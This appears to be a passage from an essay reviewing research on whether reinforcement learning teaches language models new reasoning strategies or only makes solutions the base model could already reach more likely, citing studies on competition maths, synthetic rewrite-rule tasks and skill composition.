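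*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and solved after it. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning, much smaller than the gain from learning to format its answers properly. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) made single answers from base models about as good as those from models trained with reinforcement learning. It did this without extra training, by favouring whole passages to which the model assigned high probability.

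*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this last result doesn't extend to harder problems. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the sampling method gave a base model with 4 billion parameters no consistent advantage. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt from 10 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4 percent. Making the base model start with "Alright" alone raised accuracy to 13.2 percent. So the base model could write nearly all of a solution, but it often made the wrong choice at the few points that determined how the solution would go.

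Other studies suggest that reinforcement learning changes little inside the network. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that it changes which outputs a model prefers, but not how the model represents errors in its arithmetic. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the trained model is often close to a simple adjustment of the base model. However, it also finds that hard problems and longer training do the most to expand what the model can solve.

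The clearest case for new ability comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on invented replacement rules, so they knew exactly what it had learned before reinforcement learning. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens, and it got a reward only if the final symbol was right. In the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more tokens than the limit allowed.

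Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 17.5 percent of the test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had first become better at the single rules, then begun to merge them. For example, it went straight from "bae" to "a" instead of turning "bae" into "bc" first. It kept these shortcuts and reused them on other problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in a language model with 4 billion parameters that simplified logical circuits. Its shortcuts also worked with new variables.

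This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that a base model almost never uses. But the original model may have been capable of every step of the long solution and failed only because it hit the length limit. The experiment therefore shows a model finding more efficient solutions, and is weaker evidence that a model can learn to reach answers that were entirely beyond it.

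Much of the disagreement seems to come from which skills the base model starts with. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning creates new combinations of skills if the model already has the separate skills, and otherwise only makes existing solutions more likely. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that having the separate skills wasn't enough. Its model learned to handle chains of three to five problems only if it had earlier seen examples that joined two. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and they almost never found a new kind of strategy. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the question may have no single answer, because the answer depends on which component skills a given base model has. In all of these accounts, the component skills come mostly from earlier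 training.

The two sides may also be describing the same change in different words. Suppose a long proof depends on 100 crucial choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 80 percent of the time. It will get all of them right about once in five billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the figure to 99 percent per choice, the model will succeed 37 percent of the time. The base model could already make each choice, so in that sense training only drew out an existing ability. But in practice nobody could have got the proof by sampling from the base model, even with a perfect checker. Experiments with a few hundred or a thousand attempts on school and competition problems can't show how much of the new mathematics required only choices that a base model could already sometimes make, but they do make it hard to maintain that prediction had taught the models nothing they needed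 for it.
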